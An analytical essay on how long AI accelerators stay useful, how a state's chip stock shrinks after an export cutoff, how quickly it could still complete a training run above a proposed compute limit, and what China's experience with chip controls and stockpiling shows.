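Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has measured the frontier lifespan of commercial chip designs, which is the time from when a design goes on sale to when the last known frontier model trained on it appears. Epoch defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published.

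The data include 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs. Epoch leaves out any design that trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers may use it again. It chose seven months because 95 per cent of the gaps between frontier models on the same modern design were no longer than that. For the five remaining designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median frontier lifespan is 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5). Seven older designs have a median of 2.6 years.

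These figures describe designs, and an individual chip can have a very different history. Suppose a design goes on sale in January 2020 and its last frontier model appears late in 2023, giving a frontier lifespan of 3.9 years. A company that received its chips in January 2023 would have used them on frontier models for less than a year. Another company might have moved the chips it received in 2020 to inference after two years and still be running them in 2030. Epoch's method assigns both companies' chips the same frontier lifespan and doesn't measure when either company switched them off.

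The definition also depends on what other developers do. The ten largest models keep getting larger, so a chip design can drop out of frontier training even if its chips are as fast as before and just as able to exceed a fixed training limit.

Leaving out designs still in use probably makes the median too low. A design released three years ago counts only if developers had stopped using it for frontier models by about age two and a half. If they are still using it, Epoch excludes it, even though it has already lasted longer. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which raises the median by a smaller amount.

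Records of which chips trained which models are also incomplete. In its note on missing data, Epoch counts 88 frontier models and says it identified the chips for 64 of them. It thinks only nine of the other 24 could affect the result. But with just five modern designs, a change to one could move the median noticeably.

### When a chip is worth running

An owner should keep running a chip as long as an hour of its output is worth more than the electricity and upkeep for that hour. Let v be the value of an hour's output, P the power the chip needs in kilowatts, p the price of a kilowatt-hour, and u the cost of an hour's upkeep. The rule is to run the chip while

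v > P × p + u

The power P should include the chip's share of the power used by the server, network and cooling. An H100 alone draws up to 0.7 kW, and 1.4 kW is a reasonable figure with these overheads. Upkeep includes data centre space, staff and repairs. The purchase price does not appear in the rule because the owner has already paid it.

For a late-2026 example, take the spot rent of $2.75 as the value of an hour and assume that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs $0.36 an hour for space in a data centre, apart from power. If the same amount covers the H100's upkeep, an hour costs

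1.4 × $0.10 + $0.36 = $0.50

The H100 rents for five and a half times what it costs to run. It gives off more heat than the A100, so its space may cost more, but even if the price of space doubled, the total running cost would be $0.86 an hour, less than a third of the rent. If the owner rented it out only 70 per cent of the time, it would still bring in an average of about $1.93 an hour.

With the other figures unchanged, the owner should switch the chip off only if electricity rose above $1.70 per kilowatt-hour or the rent fell by 82 per cent, to $0.50. Zeoli estimates that A100 rents have fallen by 18 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate, the H100's rent would take about eight and a half years to fall that far, and the oldest H100s would then be about 12 years old. Many of them might have failed by then, so running costs may never be the reason for retiring them.

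A government may value a chip's computing at more than its market rent. If it wants to finish a forbidden training run, it can keep the chip running even when no customer would pay enough to cover the electricity.

### Why owners replace working chips

An old chip can earn several times its running cost, but owners sometimes retire one that still works because a better chip could use the same power and space.

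Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives Nebius's list prices from 1 October 2026 as $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At those prices, a 1.4-megawatt site running 1,000 H100s would bring in $4,500 an hour. Suppose a B200 needs 2 kW including overheads and costs $50,000 including its share of the server. The site could run 700 B200s and bring in $5,950 an hour. Their purchase price, spread over five years, comes to about $800 an hour. The owner would therefore gain about $650 an hour by replacing the H100s, before finance and installation costs, even though each H100 would still have been earning $4.00 an hour more than it cost to run.

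The owner has this choice only if someone will sell the B200s. Under a cutoff, no imported chips compete with the H100s for the site's power, so the owner only has to compare what the H100s earn with what they cost to run. A working chip that a cloud company would have scrapped or sold in year six may therefore stay in use until it fails, because the cutoff removes the main reason for retiring it early.

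Older chips also move to less demanding work as newer ones arrive. SiliconANGLE describes a typical sequence in which a GPU spends its first two years training large models, the next two answering users' requests as they arrive, and years five and six on jobs that can wait. If no newer chips arrive, the best installed ones can keep training models. The target would then have fewer good chips for inference, and some of the harm would fall on its companies and consumers.

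Old chips also lose customers to newer ones, and a cutoff may leave some of this competition in place. If companies in the target country can still rent computing abroad or pay for foreign AI models, cheaper foreign services will lower what the country's own chips can earn. The members of the agreement could end those services too, but that would send customers back to the old chips.

China offers a partial test because export controls already restrict its chip supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a quote from October 2026 for a five-year lease on 128 H100 servers in eastern China. The price is 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. This is only 3.4 per cent below a quote for a one-year lease in the north-west. If the supplier had expected rents to fall by 18 per cent a year, a fair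 five-year price would have been about 30 per cent below the one-year price. The supplier seems to expect H100s to remain valuable until 2031.

But no customer had signed at that price, and H100 rents also rose outside China, so the controls cannot be the only explanation. Chinese buyers also have domestic alternatives. In September 2026 a server with Huawei's 910C chips was offered at 66,000 yuan a month, close to the 69,000 yuan for one with H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. These prices come from Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. After a cutoff, chips like the 910C would still compete with the imported ones.

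### When power is scarce

The argument so far suggests that owners retire old chips fastest where power is scarce and new chips are available, because they must switch off an old chip to free up power for a new one. Recent experience only partly supports this.

Data-centre capacity was tight in 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter to September, against a forecast of $50.7 billion. The company said this was because some partners did not have data-centre capacity ready in time, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* ("Microsoft extends data-centre life to 25 years"). Yet A100 rents rose that year, and in August CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029, according to Zeoli. Some owners with access to newer chips evidently still thought the old ones were worth powering.

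One reason may be that new chips often can't directly replace old ones. Rajgopal notes that new accelerators may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. In China, data centres are moving from cabinets that draw 7 or 10 kW to liquid-cooled ones that draw 20, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. A room built for the older cabinets may be of little use except for older chips. Demand in 2026 was also strong enough for owners to find customers for both old and new chips, which might not be true in a slump.

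Suppose a country short of power suffers a complete cutoff and makes no accelerators of its own. It will switch off its least efficient chips first, but it can store them to replace chips that fail later. If it has 100,000 identical accelerators and power for only 80,000, it loses no usable computing until more than 20,000 have failed. Even if the idle chips failed as fast as the running ones, that would take more than two years at an annual failure rate of 9 per cent and about seven years at 3 per cent. The power shortage would leave the country with less computing at the start but lengthen the lag.

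When power is short, a country that makes its own chips would retire an imported chip if a domestic one could do enough extra work with the same electricity to justify its cost. The imported chips' economic life would then be shorter than under a complete cutoff. But the country would be replacing them to get more computing from its power supply, so counting them as losses would overstate the effect of the cutoff.

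## How fast a stock shrinks once deliveries stop

A state under a complete cutoff has little reason to scrap working chips, so its stock shrinks mainly through failures. How much this matters depends on what the state wants the chips for. A state trying to keep up with rivals that are still buying could lose half of its relative position in about eight months, but the same chips, failing at the same rate, might take seven years to become half as useful for finishing a forbidden training run.

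### The stock model

Let N be the installed stock in H100-equivalents, f the annual failure rate and D the capacity delivered over the coming year. Ignoring failures among chips that arrive during the year,

N next year = (1 − f) × N + D

The first term is the number of chips that survive this year. A complete cutoff sets D to zero, so the stock follows the survival curve, and N × (1 − f)^t chips remain after t years.

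The examples below use a failure rate of 9 per cent, from Meta's Llama 3 run. That rate is probably too high for permanent losses, so the examples overstate how effective a cutoff would be.

Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and its stock has been growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. A year ago it had 400,000, of which 364,000 still work, and it has received another 636,000 since. If deliveries kept growing at the same pace, it would receive 1.59 million over the next year and end up with 2.5 million. If deliveries stopped now, it would have 910,000 after a year. The gap is entirely due to the missing deliveries, because the 90,000 failures would have happened anyway. The stock would then fall to 828,000 after two years and 754,000 after three.

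A cutoff shrinks the stock much less if smuggling or domestic production still supplies some chips. The stock stops falling once this inflow equals the losses (D = f × N). At a 9 per cent annual failure rate, 90,000 H100-equivalents a year would hold the stock at a million indefinitely. That is less than 6 per cent of the 1.59 million the state had expected to receive. With half that inflow, 45,000 a year, the stock would fall towards 500,000 rather than zero, and after three years it would still be about 877,000. Blocking 95 per cent of planned deliveries would be very successful by the usual standards of trade sanctions, but it would barely reduce the computing power the state already had.

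The stock in use may grow at first, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running. If a country had the same proportion of chips waiting to be installed when deliveries stopped, its running capacity would rise by 25 per cent as they were installed. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, capacity would take almost two and a half years to fall back to its level on the day of the cutoff. The 16 million estimate assumes a delay of three months between sale and operation, and the real delay could differ a lot between countries.

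### Most of the chips are young

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when H100 sales took off, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year is for total capacity since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

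The growth rate determines how old the chips are. If a stock has grown steadily by 2.5 times a year, it was 40 per cent of its present size a year ago (1 / 2.5), so at least 60 per cent of it arrived within the past year. Two years ago it was 16 per cent of its present size, so at least 84 per cent is less than two years old. The average age is a little over one year. Failures remove some of the older chips, so at a 9 per cent annual failure rate the two shares rise to about 64 and 87 per cent.

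Sales records give a rough check on these shares. Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 per cent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If sales had grown steadily at 2.5 times a year, chips sold before 2024 would have made up 16 per cent. The world's chips were therefore younger than the simple calculation suggests, as expected after the surge of 2023. The check is rough because Epoch's records start in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and because the upper end of most of its 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower end.

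The stock would therefore be young when a cutoff began. If accelerators start to wear out in large numbers at, say, seven years old, most of the chips would be five or six years from that age. A country that had already struggled to buy chips would have an older stock, which would start to wear out sooner.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these estimates, does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Epoch thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, and that retirements have little effect on the total because deployments are growing so fast. The stock model also implies a small effect. With an annual failure rate of 9 per cent and growth of 2.5 times a year, the average chip has been in service for only about a year. About 9 per cent of all the capacity ever sold would therefore have failed, which is less than the uncertainty in the sales figures.

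This reasoning stops applying to a state once its deliveries end, because new chips no longer offset the losses. Epoch's assumption remains good for rivals that are still buying.

### Absolute and relative losses

Absolute capacity is the simplest measure of what the state has lost. It depends only on the failure rate. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, 75 per cent of the original capacity remains after three years. This is the measure that matters to a government that wants to keep running its existing AI services for roughly the same number of users.

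Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other governments would know fairly well how many chips a country had when deliveries stopped. Members would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would tend to overstate working capacity, because a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. If a violator expelled the inspectors, other governments would have to estimate its stock from the last register and an assumed failure rate.

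Relative capacity compares the state with rivals that are still buying chips. If the rivals' stock grows by a factor of g each year, the state's ratio to them after t years, as a share of the original ratio, is

(1 − f)^t / g^t

If 9 per cent of a state's chips fail each year and its rivals' computing grows 2.5 times a year, the ratio of its computing to theirs after three years is 0.754 / 15.6, or about 5 per cent, of what it was. A state that began level with its rivals would have about a twentieth of their computing.

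Nearly all of this loss comes from the rivals' growth. Even if none of the state's chips failed, its ratio would fall to 6.4 per cent of the original after three years, compared with 3.3 per cent at a 20 per cent failure rate. The dispute over how long GPUs last therefore makes little difference to this measure. The forecast of chip production matters much more, since the state would still have 22 per cent of its original ratio after three years if the rivals' growth slowed to 1.5 times a year.

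The ratio also depends on the unit of computing. H100-equivalents leave out memory and the connections between chips, which have improved quickly in recent designs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If rivals' capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold a year for three years, the state's ratio for this kind of work would fall below 1 per cent. One year of growth is a weak basis for a three-year projection, but H100-equivalents probably understate how fast an old stock falls behind at running agents.

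A compute agreement might also limit the rivals' chips. If rivals could only replace chips that failed, their stock would stay constant and the state's ratio after three years would be 75 per cent, the same as its absolute capacity. The draft would let the coalition's executive council cap the world's annual production of AI chips at a level that covers replacing ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". If that expansion were 10 per cent a year, the ratio after three years would be 57 per cent. If nobody received new chips and all stocks failed at the same rate, the ratio would not change.

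A violator's stock therefore shrinks rapidly relative to the members' stocks only if the agreement restricts how members use their chips but lets them keep buying more. If the agreement also froze the members' stocks, the violator would avoid most of this relative loss, which would remove much of the threat of a cutoff in the first few years.

### How long a forbidden run would take

A state's ability to exceed a fixed training limit depends on how many operations its linked chips can perform in a given time. Take a million H100s, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and suppose that training achieves 40 per cent of the rated speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds they perform

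10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

A million H100s would take about 15 days to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI has described as the largest known training run. The million is a round number to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate of any country's stock.

The table follows this stock after a cutoff at a 9 per cent annual failure rate.

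| Years since last delivery | Capacity left | Share of original ratio to rivals growing 2.5 times a year | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 15 days |
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 16 days |
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 19 days |
| 5 | 62% | 0.6% | 23 days |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% | 28 days |

Three years after the cutoff, the state has fallen far behind its rivals, but the forbidden training run takes less than a week longer than it would have at the start.

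The run would be much shorter under a strict limit. A million H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes, and the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models in about four minutes.

One can also ask how small the stock would have to become before a cutoff prevented a run. If C is the size of the run, R the rated speed of a chip, k the share of that speed achieved and T the time available in seconds, the state needs

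C / (R × k × T)

working chips. Completing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days takes about 480,000 H100s. A stock of a million would fall to that number in nearly eight years at a 9 per cent failure rate and in about 24 years at 3 per cent. If the state could wait six months for the result, it would need only about 80,000 chips, and at 9 per cent the stock would stay above that level for more than 26 years. Completing 10^24 FLOP in 30 days takes fewer than 1,000 chips. The longer periods are unrealistic because the chips would presumably wear out first, but physical wear would have to be severe before failures alone made a forbidden run impossible.

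Some of the assumptions behind the 15-day figure make it too high, and others make it too low. The assumed speed is conservative. In their calculation for 16 H100s, Scher and colleagues use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed, and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they call "realistic but optimistic". At that speed, a million H100s would finish the run in about six days. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not get round the limit, because under the draft an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

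It is more doubtful that all million chips can work on the same run. Chips constantly exchange results during training. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods therefore needs much higher bandwidth than inference, and chips joined by slow cables can in effect do only inference. A cluster of a million H100s would be about as large as the world's largest data centre in 2026. The largest that Epoch AI had observed by the end of May was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch projected that Colossus 2 in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million in July.

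A country with a million accelerators would probably have them spread over many sites. If its largest linked group had 100,000 H100s, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days instead of 15, giving governments much more time to stop it while it is under way. The other 900,000 chips would help only if the state could connect the sites well enough to train across them. But 100,000 linked H100s would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so the need to link chips would offer little protection under a limit as low as the draft's.

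The calculation also leaves out faults and preparation. If the state kept a sixth of its chips as spares, in line with the highest estimate from the Delta study, the run would take 17 days instead of 15. Preparation could take much longer, because the state would have to gather data, test its code on smaller runs and reassign chips that were serving users. A government that planned its violation would do most of this before deliveries stopped, though the other members might notice.

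Finally, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a fixed target, while the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for three more years, a leading run would be 125 times as large, and the surviving 754,000 chips would need more than six and a half years to complete one. The state could still complete a run as large as the leading ones when the cutoff began, but it could not match the new ones. If the agreement held, though, its members would not be training such large models either.

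### Better algorithms on the same chips

A fixed stock can train better models over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a stock that had lost a quarter of its chips after three years could do about 20 times as much work as the full stock could with the original methods (0.754 × 27).

That estimate is more than two years old, and the rate may have changed. Epoch AI's more recent figures are for inference, where the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Those costs also reflect newer chips, which a state under a cutoff can't buy, so they are a poor guide to what it would gain from better software alone. In an analysis of a possible computing shortage, Epoch AI expects gains in training and inference to let smaller,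 cheaper models quickly match today's best ones, which at least suggests that progress has not stopped.

The calculation does not need a precise rate of algorithmic progress. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, algorithms only have to improve by about 10 per cent a year to make up for the loss. Even if progress were far slower than the 2024 estimate, a stock that received no new chips would become better at producing capable models.

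Progress may also come in jumps. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that such jumps might come with little warning. For a state under a cutoff, one jump of that size would more than offset 20 years of chip failures at 9 per cent a year.

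To gain from better algorithms, the state would have to learn of them or discover them itself, and discovery requires experiments that use some of its remaining chips. If the agreement's research restrictions worked, the state would have fewer published methods to copy. Better algorithms also do little to improve its position relative to rivals, who can use them too.

Algorithmic gains don't help a state exceed a limit set in FLOP any sooner. A run of 10^24 FLOP contains the same number of operations whatever the algorithm, but a better algorithm produces a more capable model. If algorithmic gains made each operation three times as productive every year, the members would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to hold capability constant. They would also have to lower the draft's threshold for monitoring groups of chips from 16 H100-equivalents to less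 than one over the same period. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.

The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the executive council's approval. If the United States or China were the violator, it could veto the change.

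### Whether new chips make old ones unimportant

As long as new chips keep arriving, old ones soon become a small share of the total. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the chips in place today will make up only about 6 per cent of the world's capacity in three years, even if none of them fail. According to a July 2026 New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's newsletter *Weekly*, the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips and were on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. That projection appears to apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips, but Epoch's figure is for computing power, so the number of chips should grow more slowly if each new generation is faster. New designs also displace old ones quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely replaced the H100 and H200 in its sales,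 and one Blackwell chip, the B300, now provides most of the computing capacity the company sells.

If that growth continues, inspectors who track only new production will soon cover nearly all the world's computing. They will also avoid the hardest part of the job, which is finding old chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On this view, finding old chips is politically and practically difficult, and it would extend control over only a small and shrinking share of the total.

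Scher and colleagues reply that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, and the training-run arithmetic supports this. Ten thousand H100s are 0.05 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, yet they could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the world's stock grew tenfold, their share would fall to 0.005 per cent, but the run would still take about three days.

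Which side is right depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. In an economic or military contest, the side with more computing can run more AI systems, so a small share is a handicap, and old chips become less important as new ones arrive. Scher and colleagues, however, think a single superintelligence could destroy humanity wherever someone built it, so a rival's larger stock would be no defence. A run of 10^24 FLOP may be nowhere near large enough to pose that danger, which is a reason to set the limit higher. The violator would then need more chips, but those chips' share of the world's stock would still make no difference.

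Another weakness of the argument from growth is that the agreement itself may slow that growth. If a production cap let the world's capacity grow by 10 per cent a year, the chips in place at the start would still supply 57 per cent of it after three years, even if 9 per cent of them failed each year. The old chips become a negligible share only if the members keep producing new ones at roughly the present rate.

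The reply also weakens the case for leaving existing chips in service, as the draft does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members instead decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, giving other governments far more time to intervene.

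## Stockpiling, and the record of the chip controls on China

All the calculations so far start from the stock a state has on the day deliveries stop. A state that expects a cutoff can increase that stock by buying early, unless the agreement already limits how fast members may buy. A government planning a violation is well placed to do this because it knows about the violation before anyone else.

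The gain depends on how long the warning lasts and how much faster the state can buy. If it normally receives D H100-equivalents a year and multiplies that rate by m for the last w years before the cutoff, it gains an extra

(m − 1) × D × w

Suppose a state would have had a million H100-equivalents on the day of the cutoff and normally receives 600,000 a year. If it doubles its purchases in the six months before the cutoff, it has 1.3 million instead. At a 9 per cent annual failure rate, the larger stock takes about 2.8 years to fall to a million. Six months of warning therefore gives the state almost three more years if it wants to keep a given amount of computing, but only about three months if it wants to keep its position relative to rivals whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

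Extra orders add to the stock only if the seller can deliver the chips before the cutoff. In a shortage, those orders join a queue. Other governments might notice the rush, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary demand, since at growth of 2.5 times a year, purchases already rise by a factor of about 1.6 every six months.

### What a buyer can store

Besides finished accelerators, a buyer can stockpile their parts or the machines that make those parts. The main parts are high-bandwidth memory and processor dies. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits, before a plant packages it with memory.

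| Item | What the buyer still needs | How it keeps its value | Main cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Servers, power, cooling | Same speed, but newer chips lower the price | Lost use while idle |
| Processor dies | Memory, packaging, circuit boards | Keep for years if sealed, but the design ages | Money tied up |
| High-bandwidth memory | Dies built for that type of memory, packaging | Fits several processors until a new type replaces it | Money tied up |
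| Chipmaking tools | Engineers, materials, spare parts | Can make new designs for many years | Purchase price, factory space, upkeep |

In the stock model, stockpiled chips and parts are a fixed quantity that runs down, while stockpiled tools let the state keep making chips after the cutoff.

The owner of an H100 stored in a warehouse forgoes $2.25 an hour, which is the late-2026 spot rent of $2.75 minus a running cost of $0.50. Over a year, that comes to almost $20,000 if customers would have rented the chip all the time. Most early buyers therefore install and use their chips, so a "stockpile" of accelerators is mostly in ordinary data centres. Storing chips makes sense for spares, or when the buildings and power aren't ready.

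Scarcity can make stockpiling profitable. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites one person who said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Someone who had kept such a server unused for that year would have gained about $600,000 in resale value and lost perhaps $160,000 in rent.

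### Buying ahead of the rules

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had more than a year's warning that it could lose its chip supply. The United States put it on an export blacklist in May 2019. In May 2020 it also barred foreign plants that use American tools from making chips to Huawei's designs, with 120 days' grace for orders already in production. Huawei reported inventories of 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure is reliable but includes much besides chips. Nikkei Asia, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2020 that the company held up to two years' supply of the most important American chips.

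In 2021 Huawei's revenue from network operators fell by 7 per cent, while its revenue from consumer products fell by half, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. Its chip stockpile evidently protected some products much better than others. Huawei's experience is an imperfect guide to AI chips because a phone chip leaves the stockpile when Huawei sells the phone, while an accelerator stays in the data centre and keeps computing. A stockpile of AI chips of the same relative size should therefore last longer.

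Controls aimed at AI chips began in October 2022 with limits on arithmetic speed and on how fast a chip exchanges data with others, which ended sales of the A100 to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024.

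The US government restricted both models in October 2023. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately. Chips scheduled for delivery in 2024 could no longer arrive legally.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, which makes it good at inference. According to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April Washington required a licence for the H20, again with immediate effect. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 27 April show H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship.

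ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the quantities of each chip that Chinese customers probably bought legally:

| Chip | Sales ended | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The numbers come from Epoch AI's data. The A100 row is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and an analyst has to guess China's share. Nvidia made the other three for China, so its reported revenue is a better guide. The table does not separate chips that companies bought because a rule was coming from chips they would have bought anyway. Demand for AI was rising quickly throughout, so although the reported orders exceeded what companies needed that month, they don't prove that anyone meant to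 hoard.

Estimates for parts are less certain. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The companies that ordered the dies had concealed that Huawei was the real customer, so Huawei was evading an existing rule as well as stockpiling. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 of the later 910C, which contains two of the same dies, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, so it did not need TSMC's for all of these. But the stockpile was large enough that much of what looks like Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 could have used foreign dies.

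The United States announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks of this memory, mainly from Samsung. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. A memory shortage would then appear only when the stockpile ran out, a year or more after the restrictions were announced.

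Toolmakers' sales to China also rose sharply. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict more of ASML's lithography machines, but ASML could keep shipping many of them until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's results. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders that had waited behind those of other customers, but whatever the buyers' motive, the machines arrived in China before the restrictions could block them.

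### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

The best-known use of chips bought before export controls banned their sale is DeepSeek's. In December 2024, 14 months after H800 sales ended, the company released its V3 model and reported training it on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft.

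The 2,048 chips were less than 2 per cent of the H800s that Chinese companies had bought. In ChinaTalk's follow-up article, Nick Corvino multiplies the reported GPU-hours by 1.5 because he thinks Chinese laboratories have reason to understate how much computing they use. With that adjustment, the run would still have needed less than 3 per cent of the H800s for the same 57 days.

This is one of the most direct examples of the lag on record. After the supply of H800s ended, a company with a small share of the existing chips trained a model that would have broken the proposed limit. At a 9 per cent annual failure rate, about 88,000 of the 116,000 H800s would still be working in October 2026, three years after the rule. If their owners could link them all, they could repeat V3's training run in about 32 hours.

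The lost supply may still have done harm. Corvino points out that Chinese developers train on their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and argues that they may have plenty of computing power for inference but too little to train the next generation of leading models. DeepSeek's training run for V3 was also small compared with the largest American runs, and the company did well on a fixed stock of chips partly because it found more efficient methods.

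### How much computing China has

In ChinaTalk's supply-side article, Aqib Zakaria tries to count all the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
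| Rented computing abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The count does not subtract chips that have failed, and Chinese chips may not deliver their advertised speed. Corvino's article quotes the total as 2.7 million, but the rows add up to 2.8 million.

Corvino instead estimated how much computing China's AI services and training runs require. He also arrived at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, and the two men compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement is limited confirmation, because Corvino's figure depends heavily on one assumption. His workloads need an installed base of only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. He gets to 2.8 million by assuming that just 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation, between jobs or in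 reserve.

The calculation may also count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes an allowance for inference chips that sit idle part of the time. Applying the 20 per cent instead to the chips busy at an average moment, about 271,000 on Corvino's numbers, gives a total of only 1.4 million. The supply-side count is better, though its range is already wide.

China's share of the world's AI computing capacity depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch later put the capacity located in China at about 10 per cent. The two figures are compatible because the first covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Just over 5 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is a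 little over a million.

Adding Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings the figure to about 1.7 million, or 8.5 per cent. Smuggled chips don't raise the world total, which already includes them as sales to other buyers. Adding the roughly 200,000 chips that ChinaTalk attributes to smaller Chinese chipmakers would bring the share to between 9 and 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's own total, which includes rented computing, is 14 per cent of the same 20 million. Some of the remaining gap may come from the time between the two estimates, and some from the difference between owning a chip and having it on one's territory.

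### Why this was never a clean cutoff

As an experiment on lag, the controls have an obvious attraction. A large country with a big AI industry lost legal access to the best chips, and four years have passed. The trouble is that deliveries never stopped. By ChinaTalk's count, China had legally bought about 218,000 H100-equivalents of foreign AI chips by October 2023. Chips physically in China came to 1.8 million by the end of 2025, so nearly nine-tenths of the computing there arrived after the rule that ended H800 sales. (A few of the Chinese-made chips may be older.)

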